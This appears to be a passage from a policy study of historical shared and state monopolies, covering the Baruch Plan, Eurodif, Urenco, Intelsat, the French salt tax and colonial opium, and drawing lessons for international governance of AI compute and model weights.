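President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the advisers, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount, and changed their plan before presenting it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different plan.

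| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Uranium mines | The Authority runs them | Private firms run them under international supervision | States keep them |
| Punishment | Left open | Swift, and no state can veto it | Each state punishes offenders under its own law |
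| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a stage to be negotiated | The United States gives them up late in the process | The United States destroys them within three months |

Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions. Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history page from the US Department of Energy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the advisers had deliberately avoided both penalties and the veto.

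Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the fight over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and the other countries could go to war without a vote. The critics were probably right. But Baruch stressed the issue so much in public that it became hard for him to drop it.

The order of the stages mattered more. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until near the end. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have collected the information and walked away.

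This imbalance predated Baruch. The advisers had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first task, and had reassured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down partway through.

Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones, and only then consider how to ensure compliance. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have had to disarm on trust. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the Soviet Union never expected the United States to accept.

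In late December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American approach, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still veto the plan.

### Why the plan failed

The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, blames both governments. In its account, Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty or preserved the American lead, even briefly. Truman and Baruch, it says, would not compromise either. The account overstates how close Stalin was, since the first Soviet test came more than two and a half years after the vote.

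Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to give it up. Negotiation also could not have solved the problem of inspections, because any thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it where to aim if it decided to attack the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that only a very different situation might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two powers.

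The Soviet evidence is thinner than the American, but it supports the same conclusion. Documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. His recollection is late, and he had taken part in the refusal, but he had little obvious reason to invent it.

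Stalin therefore probably would not have signed an agreement even without Baruch's changes. The original plan was also fragile. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that it relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, and so depended on the United States and the Soviet Union working together, which they had largely stopped doing by mid-1946.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe draw from it for AI

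Their most hopeful finding is that a government with a monopoly on a powerful technology seriously considered giving it up. They argue that proposals that would normally sound naive can become official policy when the technology is frightening enough and people already feel that ordinary politics has failed. Both conditions held in 1946, after a world war and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Such support may not last. Some of it came from people like Baruch, who wanted international control only if the United States made no substantial concessions.

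Secrecy also did a great deal of damage, because a government that does not know what it owns cannot easily judge what it would be trading away. In January 1946, American military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs, when the real number was about seven.

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the 1946 plan as a single case, so they give less weight to its failure than to how the people involved behaved. They also list differences that would make AI harder to control than nuclear technology. Private companies lead AI development, AI already has large commercial uses, and outsiders can verify nuclear activity more easily. A country that can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but more capable AI might keep bringing an advantage.

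One difference the study listed in 2021 was that AI technology was broadly held and public, while the secrets of the bomb were guarded. That still fits much of the science, but it fits the leading models less well now that many developers keep the weights to themselves.

### Eurodif: shares without uranium

France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif in 1973 to build one large enrichment plant at Tricastin, in southern France. The plant opened in 1979 and ran until 2012. It could perform about 10.8 million separative work units a year, enough for roughly 100 large reactors. The partners supplied money and bought enriched uranium, but France kept the technology to itself.

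Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over its 10%. Iran held this stake indirectly, through a company called Sofidif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif and the French state nuclear company owned the other 60%, while Sofidif owned 25% of Eurodif:

- Iran's share: 40% × 25% = 10%
- France's share through Sofidif: 60% × 25% = 15%

France also held about 45% of Eurodif directly in later years, which brought its total share to around 60%. Belgium and Spain each had about 11%, and Italy about 8%. France therefore had a majority of the shares. It also had the technology and hosted the plant.

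The Shah's government also lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion for the project and contracted to buy about a tenth of the plant's output. Iran now had shares, a loan and a purchase contract, and the dispute that followed was largely about whether one of these could remain in force without the others.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme. It gave up the purchase contract, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. Eurodif claimed compensation for the lost business and asked the French courts to freeze the money France owed Iran. In 1984 France's highest civil court ruled that a foreign state's legal immunity did not automatically protect such money if it belonged to the same commercial deal as the claim.

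Iran later regained interest in nuclear power and wanted its uranium after all. It argued that owning a tenth of the plant entitled it to a tenth of the product. France held that the shares gave Iran a financial interest in the company, but that Iran could get uranium only under a purchase contract, which it had cancelled. France repaid the loan in instalments from 1986, partly while it was trying to free French hostages in Lebanon, and the two governments settled in December 1991. By most accounts Iran received about $1.6 billion, including interest. It kept its shares but never received enriched uranium from the plant.

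Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The case is less clear-cut than they suggest, because Iran broke the purchase contract first. Still, Iran's 10% stake gave it no practical way to obtain uranium once the host government objected. If one of the AI consortia now under discussion put all its data centres on one member's territory, the other members could likewise be left without compute, even with a good claim in court.

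### Urenco: three governments with a veto

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany chose a different technology and a different way of sharing control. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop the gas centrifuge together. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed, so that the heavier uranium-238 moves outwards and the uranium-235 collects nearer the centre. This takes a small fraction of the electricity that a plant like Tricastin needed. Centrifuges therefore made enrichment cheaper, but also easier to hide in a small building.

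The British and Dutch governments each came to own a third of Urenco, and two German power companies shared the remaining third. The company runs the business, but the treaty gives the sensitive decisions to a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. The committee decides who may receive the technology, which information stays secret and what safeguards apply to exports. Its decisions must be unanimous, so any one government can block a transfer. The treaty also bars the partners from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs in the joint plants, or helping a country without nuclear weapons to acquire them.

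Urenco's unanimity requirement let the Dutch hold up a deal with Brazil in the late 1970s. Urenco had agreed to supply fuel for Brazil's German-built reactors, but the Dutch parliament wanted tighter control over the plutonium in the spent fuel than the British and Germans were asking for. The dispute delayed the arrangements and annoyed the other partners. Such a veto lets the most cautious member restrain the rest, but it also lets a member hold up a sale for reasons unrelated to safety.

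Urenco's members could check one another far better than Eurodif's could, because none of them had both a majority and sole possession of the technology.

### Khan and the Dutch subcontractor

The Joint Committee could veto sales, but Abdul Qadeer Khan, the man who did the most damage, gained access to the technology through his job. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory and subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in 1972. The Dutch authorities had cleared him for work of limited sensitivity, but in 1974 his employers asked him to help translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge, and he spent about two weeks in the plant at Almelo.

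After India's nuclear test in May 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Dutch officials became suspicious during 1975 and had him moved to other work. In December he travelled to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that supplied the parts, and he did not come back. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because he had never properly received the summons.

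Even with the designs, Pakistan's engineers had to buy special steel and electronics, often from the same European suppliers, and then build thousands of centrifuges that could spin for years without breaking. Pakistan could probably make weapons-grade uranium by the early or mid-1980s, and it tested bombs in 1998.

Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran owned shares in Eurodif but had failed to get any uranium from it, and it learned to enrich its own using a Urenco design that Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Iran's first working centrifuges were derived from that design.

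### Centrifuges in a black box

Urenco and its governments later found a way to sell centrifuges without sharing the design. A separate company, the Enrichment Technology Company, designs and makes the machines and installs them at the customer's plant. The customer's staff feed in uranium gas, control the flow and collect the product, but they may not open the centrifuges or see how they work inside. The industry calls this a *black box* arrangement.

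France became a customer when it needed to replace its old plant at Tricastin, which used huge amounts of electricity. The French nuclear company Areva bought half of the Enrichment Technology Company, which makes the centrifuges, and France joined the three Urenco governments in a new treaty, signed at Cardiff in 2005. France's new plant began enriching uranium in 2011. Although Areva owned half of the manufacturer, it had no access to the centrifuge design. France had earlier offered its Eurodif partners much the same arrangement, in which they owned a share but had no access to the technology. Urenco's plant in New Mexico also runs centrifuges without access to their design.

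A black box protects the centrifuge design but does not prevent misuse. An operator who never opens a centrifuge could still enrich uranium far beyond what a reactor needs by rearranging the pipes between the machines or passing the same uranium through them several times. Only inspection can catch this, which is why the IAEA inspects many such plants.

It is also unclear how well the arrangement would hold against a determined buyer. France and the United States are allies with long experience of enrichment, and they had little to gain by prising open a machine. Russia's sale of centrifuges to China from the 1990s, on similar terms, was a harder test. China has since built its own centrifuges, and the public record does not show how much it learned from the Russian ones.

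The AI equivalent would be a sealed server in the customer's building, holding weights that the customer could use but not copy. Unlike hosted access from abroad, it would let a consortium member keep running a model after a quarrel with the supplier. But the supplier would take a larger risk than Urenco does, because stolen weights can be used without further manufacturing.

### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

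Eurodif had shown that a country could pay for an enrichment plant and still go without fuel. One answer was a fuel bank, a reserve of uranium that no supplier controlled. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million towards one, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, if governments added $100 million. They did, and the IAEA approved the bank in 2010. Its storage building opened in 2017 at a metals plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, and the uranium arrived in late 2019 from French and Kazakh suppliers.

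The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor from empty or to keep it supplied for roughly three years. The world has more than 400 power reactors, so the bank could help one or two countries through a dispute but could not replace a major supplier for long.

A country must meet several conditions before the IAEA releases any uranium:

- It has lost its supply in exceptional circumstances, and cannot buy replacement uranium on the market or from another government.
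- It has an agreement that opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA inspection.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the agency's board has no open question about its compliance.
- It pays in advance, at the market price, so that the IAEA can refill the bank.

The buyer may use the uranium only to make fuel for power stations, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

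These conditions exclude some of the countries that suppliers are most likely to refuse. Iran could not have drawn on the bank while the IAEA's board was investigating its nuclear programme. The bank protects a country in good standing from losing its supply in a political or commercial dispute, but leaves suppliers free to cut off a country they suspect of wanting a bomb. This was deliberate, but it means the bank does little to address Iran's complaint about Eurodif.

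The bank also has practical limits. It stores only uranium, which must still be made into fuel assemblies designed for the reactor that will use them. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so most shipments would probably have to cross Russia or China, and the IAEA has arranged transit with both. A similar reserve of AI chips would also fall behind the frontier within a few years, whereas stored uranium stays useful for decades.

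No country is publicly known to have drawn on the bank. Its supporters can argue that it may still deter suppliers from refusing customers, because they gain less from refusing a customer who can buy elsewhere. But uranium buyers have had several competing suppliers throughout the bank's existence, which alone could explain why nobody has needed it.

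## Intelsat: a satellite monopoly owned by a consortium of states

Intelsat owned the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States founded it in August 1964 with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states. It held a near-monopoly on international satellite links for over a decade and became a private company in 2001. Unlike Eurodif and Urenco, it began without a competitor, so it is a better test of whether several states can own a monopoly together. Some researchers offer it as a template for AI.

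### Why the United States wanted partners

A communications satellite relays radio signals from one ground station to another. A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it seems to stand still in the sky. Three such satellites can cover most of the world. The American company Hughes Aircraft demonstrated the design in July 1963 with a satellite it built for NASA.

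The United States could have built the network alone. It led the world in communications satellites, and no ally had a rocket that could launch one. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, gives three main reasons why the United States looked for partners anyway.

The first was prestige. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man into space, and two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global satellite system, and he proposed both to Congress in May. The Soviet Union was ahead in rockets, so satellites offered a quicker victory than the moon. Kennedy spoke of "the impact of this adventure on the minds of men everywhere", in a passage reprinted by COMARA (2024), an association of former satellite staff.

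American officials also wanted to reach developing countries, spread American culture there and weaken their ties to the former colonial powers. A system imposed from Washington would have been poor propaganda for those aims. Any global system also needed foreign consent, because each country had to build or allow its own ground stations, and the international body that allotted radio frequencies gave every country one vote.

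The last reason was AT&T, the telephone company that handled almost all overseas calls from the United States. In 1960 it told the federal regulator that it planned its own global satellite system. Its satellites would have flown lower and moved across the sky, so the system would have needed more of them and more expensive ground stations. Most calls went between America and Europe, so officials doubted that AT&T would serve poor countries. They may have been right, but nobody can know what AT&T would have built.

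Forethought stresses that the US government chose to share the system before any ally had put much pressure on it to do so. Pelton (2025), in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, adds that the government first had in mind separate deals with individual countries, but the Europeans formed a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. The Europeans therefore had a large part in making the partners co-owners.

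### Comsat's three jobs

Congress argued over who should own the American part. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership, while Senator Robert Kerr and others wanted the telephone companies to lead. In the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962, Congress settled on a new private company, Comsat, under government supervision. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy half of its shares and the public the other half. Each group chose six of Comsat's fifteen directors, and the president appointed the other three.

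Comsat was the largest owner of Intelsat, cast the American votes and managed the satellites. The committee that governed Intelsat was supposed to supervise Comsat, but Pelton, who worked for Comsat in the 1960s, recalls that his boss, John Johnson, was both a vice-president of Comsat and the committee's chairman.

### The agreements of 1964

Governments signed one agreement, and the organisations that would pay for and use the satellites signed another. These organisations included government departments, such as the British Post Office, and companies, such as Comsat. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains both agreements.

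Each member had a *quota*, a percentage based on forecasts of its international telephone traffic. The quota determined its share of the costs and ownership, and its votes. The members expected to spend $200 million. They recovered their investment through a charge for each unit of satellite use, set to cover costs and a return on capital.

Comsat put the work out to tender and needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. The best offer won. If offers were equal in quality, price and speed, the agreement called for spreading contracts among members in proportion to their quotas. American firms such as Hughes were well ahead, so this rule could do little for European industry at first.

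Members could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but normally only to build equipment for Intelsat. The knowledge they gained made them better suppliers to the monopoly, but they had no right to use it in a competing system. The agreement also excluded technical information about rockets.

Compliance was rarely a problem. A ground station could use the satellites only with the committee's approval, a member that fell three months behind on its capital payments lost its rights, and there was little reason to smuggle a telephone circuit.

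### Counting the votes

The agreement gave Comsat 61.0% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Later members could together take no more than 17%, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. The lowest possible American share was therefore:

61.0% × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6%

Forethought puts the United States' opening share at 60.1% and its minimum share at 50.5%. The 60.1% looks like an error, because the same calculation would then give a minimum of 49.9%, and the United States could have lost its majority.

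A simple majority settled ordinary matters, so Comsat could win any such vote by itself, provided that members with at least 8.5 additional votes attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of decision needed Comsat's votes plus 12.5 more, including those on the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the charge to users and Comsat's fee as manager. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 additional votes for decisions on the satellite type, budget, contracts and launches needed to set up the first global system.

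| Members voting with Comsat | Votes they add | Enough at first (12.5)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

The negotiators seem to have set the 8.5-vote threshold with particular countries in mind. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 votes, so with their support the United States could override a united Europe after 60 days. Britain's 8.4 votes were not enough on their own. Once new members joined and the founders' quotas shrank, the three non-European allies also fell below 8.5, and Comsat needed at least one more supporter.

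The committee could pass nothing that the United States opposed, because all the other founders together had only 39 votes. Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously, but this is weak evidence of equal influence, because Comsat prepared the budgets and recommended the satellites. It could therefore avoid proposals that it expected to lose, and the other members knew that they could pass nothing without it.

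### Historians on American dominance

Historians have judged these terms more harshly than Forethought has. Siddiqi (2025), in *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, reviews Slotten's history of Intelsat's origins and says the American government promised satellites for the whole world while keeping the real power for itself. Few countries outside Western Europe received invitations to the talks. Slotten's book concludes that the United States "effectively used its economic weight and technological dominance for political gain".

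Siddiqi thinks even Slotten is too kind. He suggests that American officials may have offered small favours to newly independent countries to secure decades of control. He cites the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, in which several equatorial states claimed the orbit above their territory, as evidence that many of those countries resisted.

The membership figures support part of this criticism. More than 60 countries had joined by the end of the 1960s, according to the University of Otago. The 1964 agreement lists only 19 founders, so over 40 countries shared at most 17% of the votes. They did get the service, however. In 1965 Intelsat launched its first satellite, which could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel. By 1969 its service covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

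### New terms in 1973

The Europeans had accepted the 1964 terms partly because those terms were temporary. The agreement required a conference on permanent arrangements and aimed to have them in force by January 1970. The talks began in 1969, and the new agreement (United Nations, 1981) took effect in February 1973.

| | 1964 terms | 1973 terms |
|---|---|---|
| US votes | 61.0%, with a floor of 50.6% | At most 40% |
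| Basis of each member's share | Forecast telephone traffic | Actual use of the satellites |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own director general |
| Body with one vote per country | None | An Assembly of Parties |
| Separate satellite systems | The preamble speaks of a "single" system | Allowed after consultation |

The new Board of Governors could approve an important decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States had lost its veto, because its 40% of the votes could block the first route but it needed three other governors on its side to block the second.

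Comsat gave up management more slowly. It received a six-year contract, and at first Intelsat's secretary general could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise Comsat. A director general was to take charge of Comsat by the end of 1976 and of the whole operation in 1979. The other members thus took about 15 years to replace their original manager.

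They managed it because the first agreement required the United States to renegotiate just as its technical lead was shrinking. According to Forethought, American negotiators had expected this and so tried to prolong the temporary terms. But those terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so a country whose lead was growing could have refused to settle.

The members also disagreed about whether Intelsat should have a world monopoly. The United States wanted one, while most European countries and Japan wanted to keep the option of regional systems so that their own electronics firms would get work, according to a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. Under the compromise, a member planning domestic satellites had to consult the Board about technical compatibility. A member planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, which also considered whether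 the system would do "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. In both cases, Intelsat could only make a recommendation. Systems built solely for national security were exempt.

### How competitors got in

In its early years, Intelsat was protected more by US control of rocket launches than by its treaty. In 1965 the US government barred launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat, according to Forethought's timeline. The government also pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new undersea cables. For a few years, anyone in the West who wanted a satellite link between continents had to use Intelsat.

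American control of launches encouraged others to build their own rockets. When France and Germany needed a launch for their Symphonie satellite in 1974, the United States agreed on condition that they would not use it commercially. In many accounts, this is a main reason Europe built the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979. Pelton suggests a friendlier motive, that Europe wanted to sell launches to Intelsat. Either way, Europe no longer needed American permission to launch satellites, much as Eurodif and Urenco had given European power companies an alternative to American enriched uranium.

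Intelsat also discouraged competitors by opening membership to any member of the International Telecommunication Union, including the Soviet Union. Countries with cheap access had less reason to build their own satellites. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up Intersputnik in 1971, which remained small. Open membership suits a monopoly that wants as many customers as possible, but it would not suit one meant to keep a dangerous technology from certain countries, because those countries would still have every reason to build their own.

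The first competitors served single countries. Canada launched its own satellite in 1972, followed by the first American domestic satellite in 1974 and Indonesia's in 1976, according to the timeline in Building the World. Europe's regional system, Eutelsat, launched its first satellite in 1983. In the same year American companies applied to compete with Intelsat on international routes, and in 1984 President Reagan allowed it, even though the US government had created the monopoly. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls at once.

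### One price for every route

Intelsat was badly placed to respond to this competition because it had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. A satellite costs roughly the same whether it is full or nearly empty, so a circuit over a busy ocean costs much less to provide than one over a quiet ocean.

Suppose Intelsat runs two satellites that each cost $10 million a year (these numbers are invented). One carries 10,000 circuits on a busy route, and the other carries 2,500 on a quiet one.

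- Cost per circuit on the busy route: $10 million ÷ 10,000 = $1,000
- Cost per circuit on the quiet route: $10 million ÷ 2,500 = $4,000
- Single price that covers both: $20 million ÷ 12,500 = $1,600

A competitor with similar costs that serves only the busy route can charge $1,200 and still make a profit. If Intelsat matches that price, it must also charge $1,200 on the quiet route, and it loses $5 million a year. If it keeps its price at $1,600, it loses the customers on the busy route whose payments subsidized the quiet one.

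According to Forethought, competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to lower its prices, and its rule against price discrimination spread the cuts to developing countries, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. Rich countries gradually lost interest in supporting it. The United States had accepted the arrangement partly to win friends in the Cold War, and after 1991 it had less reason to keep paying for it.

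Other causes besides uniform pricing probably contributed. Governments were opening telephone markets to competition in the same period, and fibre would have taken much of the Atlantic traffic from satellites whatever Intelsat charged. A monopoly with no competitors could have charged one price indefinitely, but once competitors could choose their routes, Intelsat needed either a subsidy from its members or the freedom to charge more on routes with little traffic.

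Intelsat says that it transferred five satellites to a new Dutch competitor in 1998 and became a private company in 2001, after 37 years as an intergovernmental organisation. The member governments kept a small supervisory body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, to check that the company continued to serve the countries that depended on it.

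## State monopolies of salt, opium and alcohol

States have sold salt, opium and alcohol to the general public for generations, so their records show how a monopoly behaves when it has millions of buyers. The kings of France rented out their salt monopoly to private financiers, charged very different prices from one province to the next, and lost many of their customers to smugglers. Intelsat also lost business, on its busiest routes, to competitors, although it charged one price everywhere. Colonial governments in Southeast Asia took opium sales away from private contractors and ran the shops themselves. Sweden still runs alcohol shops that are not meant to maximise profit.

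### Salt in France

The French salt tax, the *gabelle*, became permanent in the fourteenth century and lasted until March 1790. By the eighteenth century the crown collected it through *tax farming*, in which a private company paid the king an agreed sum for the right to collect a tax for some years and kept whatever it collected beyond that. One company, the Ferme générale, ran the salt monopoly along with customs and tobacco. It collected up to half of the crown's ordinary revenue, according to the *Dictionnaire numérique de la Ferme générale (XVIIe-XVIIIe siècles)*. The king got a predictable income without building a tax office, but the company had a strong incentive to take as much as it could from taxpayers.

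Salt suited a monopoly because people needed it to preserve food and it came from only a few places. In the high-tax region around Paris, people could buy it only from official warehouses. *The Political Costs of Taxation* (Davoine, Enguehard and Kolesnikov, 2025) reports that in 1781 a *minot* of salt, about 48 kg, cost 1.5 livres in parts of Brittany and more than 60 livres around Paris. In the high-tax region, production accounted for only 3% of the price, transport for 13% and tax for the rest.

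The company required people to buy salt, because high prices would normally have led them to buy less. In the high-tax region, every fourteen people over the age of eight had to buy one minot a year between them, or about 3.4 kg each. At 56 livres a minot, this cost each person four livres a year, according to the history blog rodama1789 (2022). The quota was close to what an adult needed, so the monopoly worked much like a head tax. The quota also protected the company's income, since a family that already had its legal salt had less use for smuggled salt.

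The burden was heavy, though historians disagree about how heavy. Davoine and colleagues put it at about 5% of an ordinary peasant household's income in the high-tax region, while *Extractive Taxation and the French Revolution* (Giommoni, Loumeau and Tabellini, 2026) uses an older estimate of 13%.

### Smuggling across the Breton border

Brittany kept its exemption from the salt tax when it joined France in 1532. The crown banned stockpiles of salt within two leagues of Brittany's border with the high-tax provinces of Maine and Anjou, and limited households there to six months' supply. North of the Loire, the company posted guards along three successive lines. Its armed force across France numbered 19,500 men in 1768 by one estimate and 21,200 in 1774 by another, according to rodama1789's *The gabelle* (2022).

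Smuggled salt became more expensive with each line it crossed. Legay's *Bretagne* gives the black-market prices in sous per pound. A livre was worth 20 sous, and a minot held about 100 pounds.

| Place | Sous per pound | Livres per minot |
|---|---|---|
| Brittany, legal price | About 0.5 | 2 to 3 |
| Maine | 2 | 10 |
| Past the second line | 3 | 15 |
| Past the third line | 4 | 20 |
| Mayenne | 6 | 30 |
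| Beyond Mayenne | 7 | 35 |
| High-tax region, official price | Up to 12.4 | Up to 62 |

These prices let us apply the diversion inequality, R > C + p × F, to a real border. In 1763 guards caught a band with six horses carrying 1,400 pounds of salt, about 233 pounds per horse, according to rodama1789's *Salt smuggling* (2022). Suppose one of those horses had got past Mayenne. Davoine and colleagues cite an estimate that the guards intercepted about 10% of smuggled Breton salt, and one smuggler caught in a mounted band faced a fine of 300 livres. The value of the horse (100 livres) and the cost of helpers and hiding places (15 livres) are guesses.

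- Cost of the salt in Brittany: 7 livres
- Sale at 7 sous a pound: 233 × 7 = 1,631 sous, or about 82 livres
- Premium (R): 82 − 7 = 75 livres
- Loss if caught (F): 300 + 100 + 7 = 407 livres
- Expected loss (p × F): 0.1 × 407 = about 41 livres
- Expected gain: 75 − 15 − 41 = 19 livres

A labourer earned roughly one livre a day, so the trip was worth about three weeks' wages. The guards would have had to catch about 15% of such loads to make the trip unprofitable.

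A smuggler on foot did worse, because the fine was no smaller for a small load. Someone who carried 50 pounds of salt past Mayenne made about 16 livres, but a 10% chance of the usual 200-livre fine meant an expected loss of 20. People still smuggled on foot, though some probably faced a risk below 10%, and anyone fetching salt for the family saved the full official price, nearly 30 livres on the same load.

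The authorities also punished people who could not pay by turning their fines into forced labour. André Rousseau, a weaver's son caught with a loaded horse in 1764, got three years in the prison at Brest in place of a 200-livre fine. This was a much heavier penalty than the fine for a poor man, but it did not stop the trade.

Jacques Necker, Louis XVI's finance minister, reported that courts around Laval and Angers convicted an average of 2,342 men, 896 women and 201 children a year in the early 1780s. The salt court at Laval tried only about 160 people a year between 1759 and 1788, so Necker's figure must cover many courts. More than half of the people tried at Laval were women, and most of the accused were petty smugglers. Most of those who gave an occupation were textile workers or farm labourers.

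### Tougher courts and more riots

Local judges often sympathised with the smugglers. Parishes were supposed to ring the church bell for a quarter of an hour when smugglers passed, but Legay, in *Faux-saunage*, blames the survival of smuggling largely on local authorities' failure to cooperate. The company even had to fight over seawater, which farmers near the coast wanted for treating their seed grain, but which the law forbade people to collect in case they boiled it down for salt.

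In the 1730s and early 1740s the crown took smuggling cases from local judges and gave them to special courts, whose judges it appointed and could dismiss. A trial could now finish within 24 hours, and the testimony of two guards was enough to convict. The guards earned a bonus for each conviction, which gave them a reason to lie. The new courts tried more than 30,000 smugglers before the Revolution.

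Davoine and colleagues measured the effect on public order by comparing places within 50 km of either side of the salt border, before and after the reform. Conflicts over salt smuggling rose about twentyfold on the high-tax side. The increase was largest where the price gap was widest, and there was no increase where the gap was too small to make smuggling profitable. In one case from 1753, guards near the northern border caught a woman with illegal salt. A crowd of 400, three-quarters of them women, came after the guards with pitchforks and stones.

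Davoine and colleagues also use the comparison to estimate that the crown could have avoided these conflicts by cutting the price in the high-tax region by 38%. This would have cost only 13% of its salt revenue, presumably because many people would have gone back to buying legally. They infer from the crown's failure to do this that it valued peace on the border at less than 13% of the revenue. That assumes the ministers knew they had this choice, and by the 1780s the government was nearly bankrupt and may not have been able to give up the money even if it thought peace was worth it.

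Giommoni and colleagues also compared places near the tax borders and found more riots on the high-tax side, starting in the 1760s and peaking in the 1780s. Their result does not depend on clashes with smugglers, so resentment of the tax itself probably mattered as well as the harsh policing. But customs duties often changed at the same borders, so it is hard to say how much of the anger was about salt. The economist Le Trosne argued before the Revolution that the salt and tobacco taxes cost the nation a great deal and brought the king little.

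### Opium: from private farms to government shops

European colonies in Southeast Asia also began with tax farming. In the nineteenth century they auctioned the right to sell opium in a district, usually to a group of Chinese merchants. The winner prepared the opium for smoking, ran the shops and hired men to look for smugglers. On Java, Dutch officials suspected the tax farmers of being among the biggest smugglers. A farmer had to buy his official supply from the government at a high price, so he could make more by selling cheap illegal opium in his licensed shops. There it was almost impossible to tell from the legal kind.

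The Dutch replaced the farms with a government monopoly, the *Opiumregie*. They tried it on the island of Madura in 1894, extended it to all of Java over the next ten years and later to the other islands. A state factory packed opium in small sealed tubes, and officials on fixed salaries sold them at fixed prices. Police could now recognise smuggled opium because it did not come in these tubes, and sellers no longer earned more by selling more. The French set up a similar monopoly in Indochina, and the British took over the farms in Singapore and the rest of the Straits Settlements in 1910.

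Some of these governments then tried to limit who could buy. In the 1890s British officials in Lower Burma drew up a register of Burmese users and banned sales to any other Burmese. The Dutch required licences in some districts and banned opium in others. Japan went furthest. In its colony of Taiwan, it registered about 170,000 smokers around 1900 and added few new ones afterwards. By the late 1930s fewer than 20,000 were left, mainly because the old smokers had died. Registration probably helped, but Taiwan was also becoming richer and better educated, and opium was going out of fashion among the young.

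### Did officials come to depend on opium?

In the late nineteenth century, British and French colonies in Southeast Asia drew up to 50% of their revenue from opium taxes (Kim, 2020, *Empires of Vice*). The share was highest in places like the Straits Settlements, where the government could not easily tax imports instead because Singapore was a free port. It was lower in the Dutch East Indies, probably between a tenth and a fifth in the same period, and only a few percent by the late 1930s.

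Officials who had promised to suppress opium therefore had a reason to go slowly. In 1925 the Straits government, worried about losing the income, set up a reserve fund to replace it, and it was still selling opium when Japan invaded in 1941. In November 1943 Britain and the Netherlands announced they would not restore the monopolies after the war. By then Japan had occupied both countries' colonies in the region, so neither government was giving up any current revenue there.

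According to Kim's research, however, some of the pressure to restrict opium came from the same colonial officials. *Empires of vice*, Berridge's (2021) review of Kim's book, describes them as trying to solve local problems, with London and Paris too far away to direct them. The reserve fund fits both accounts, because a government would have set money aside only if it depended on opium and had some intention of stopping.

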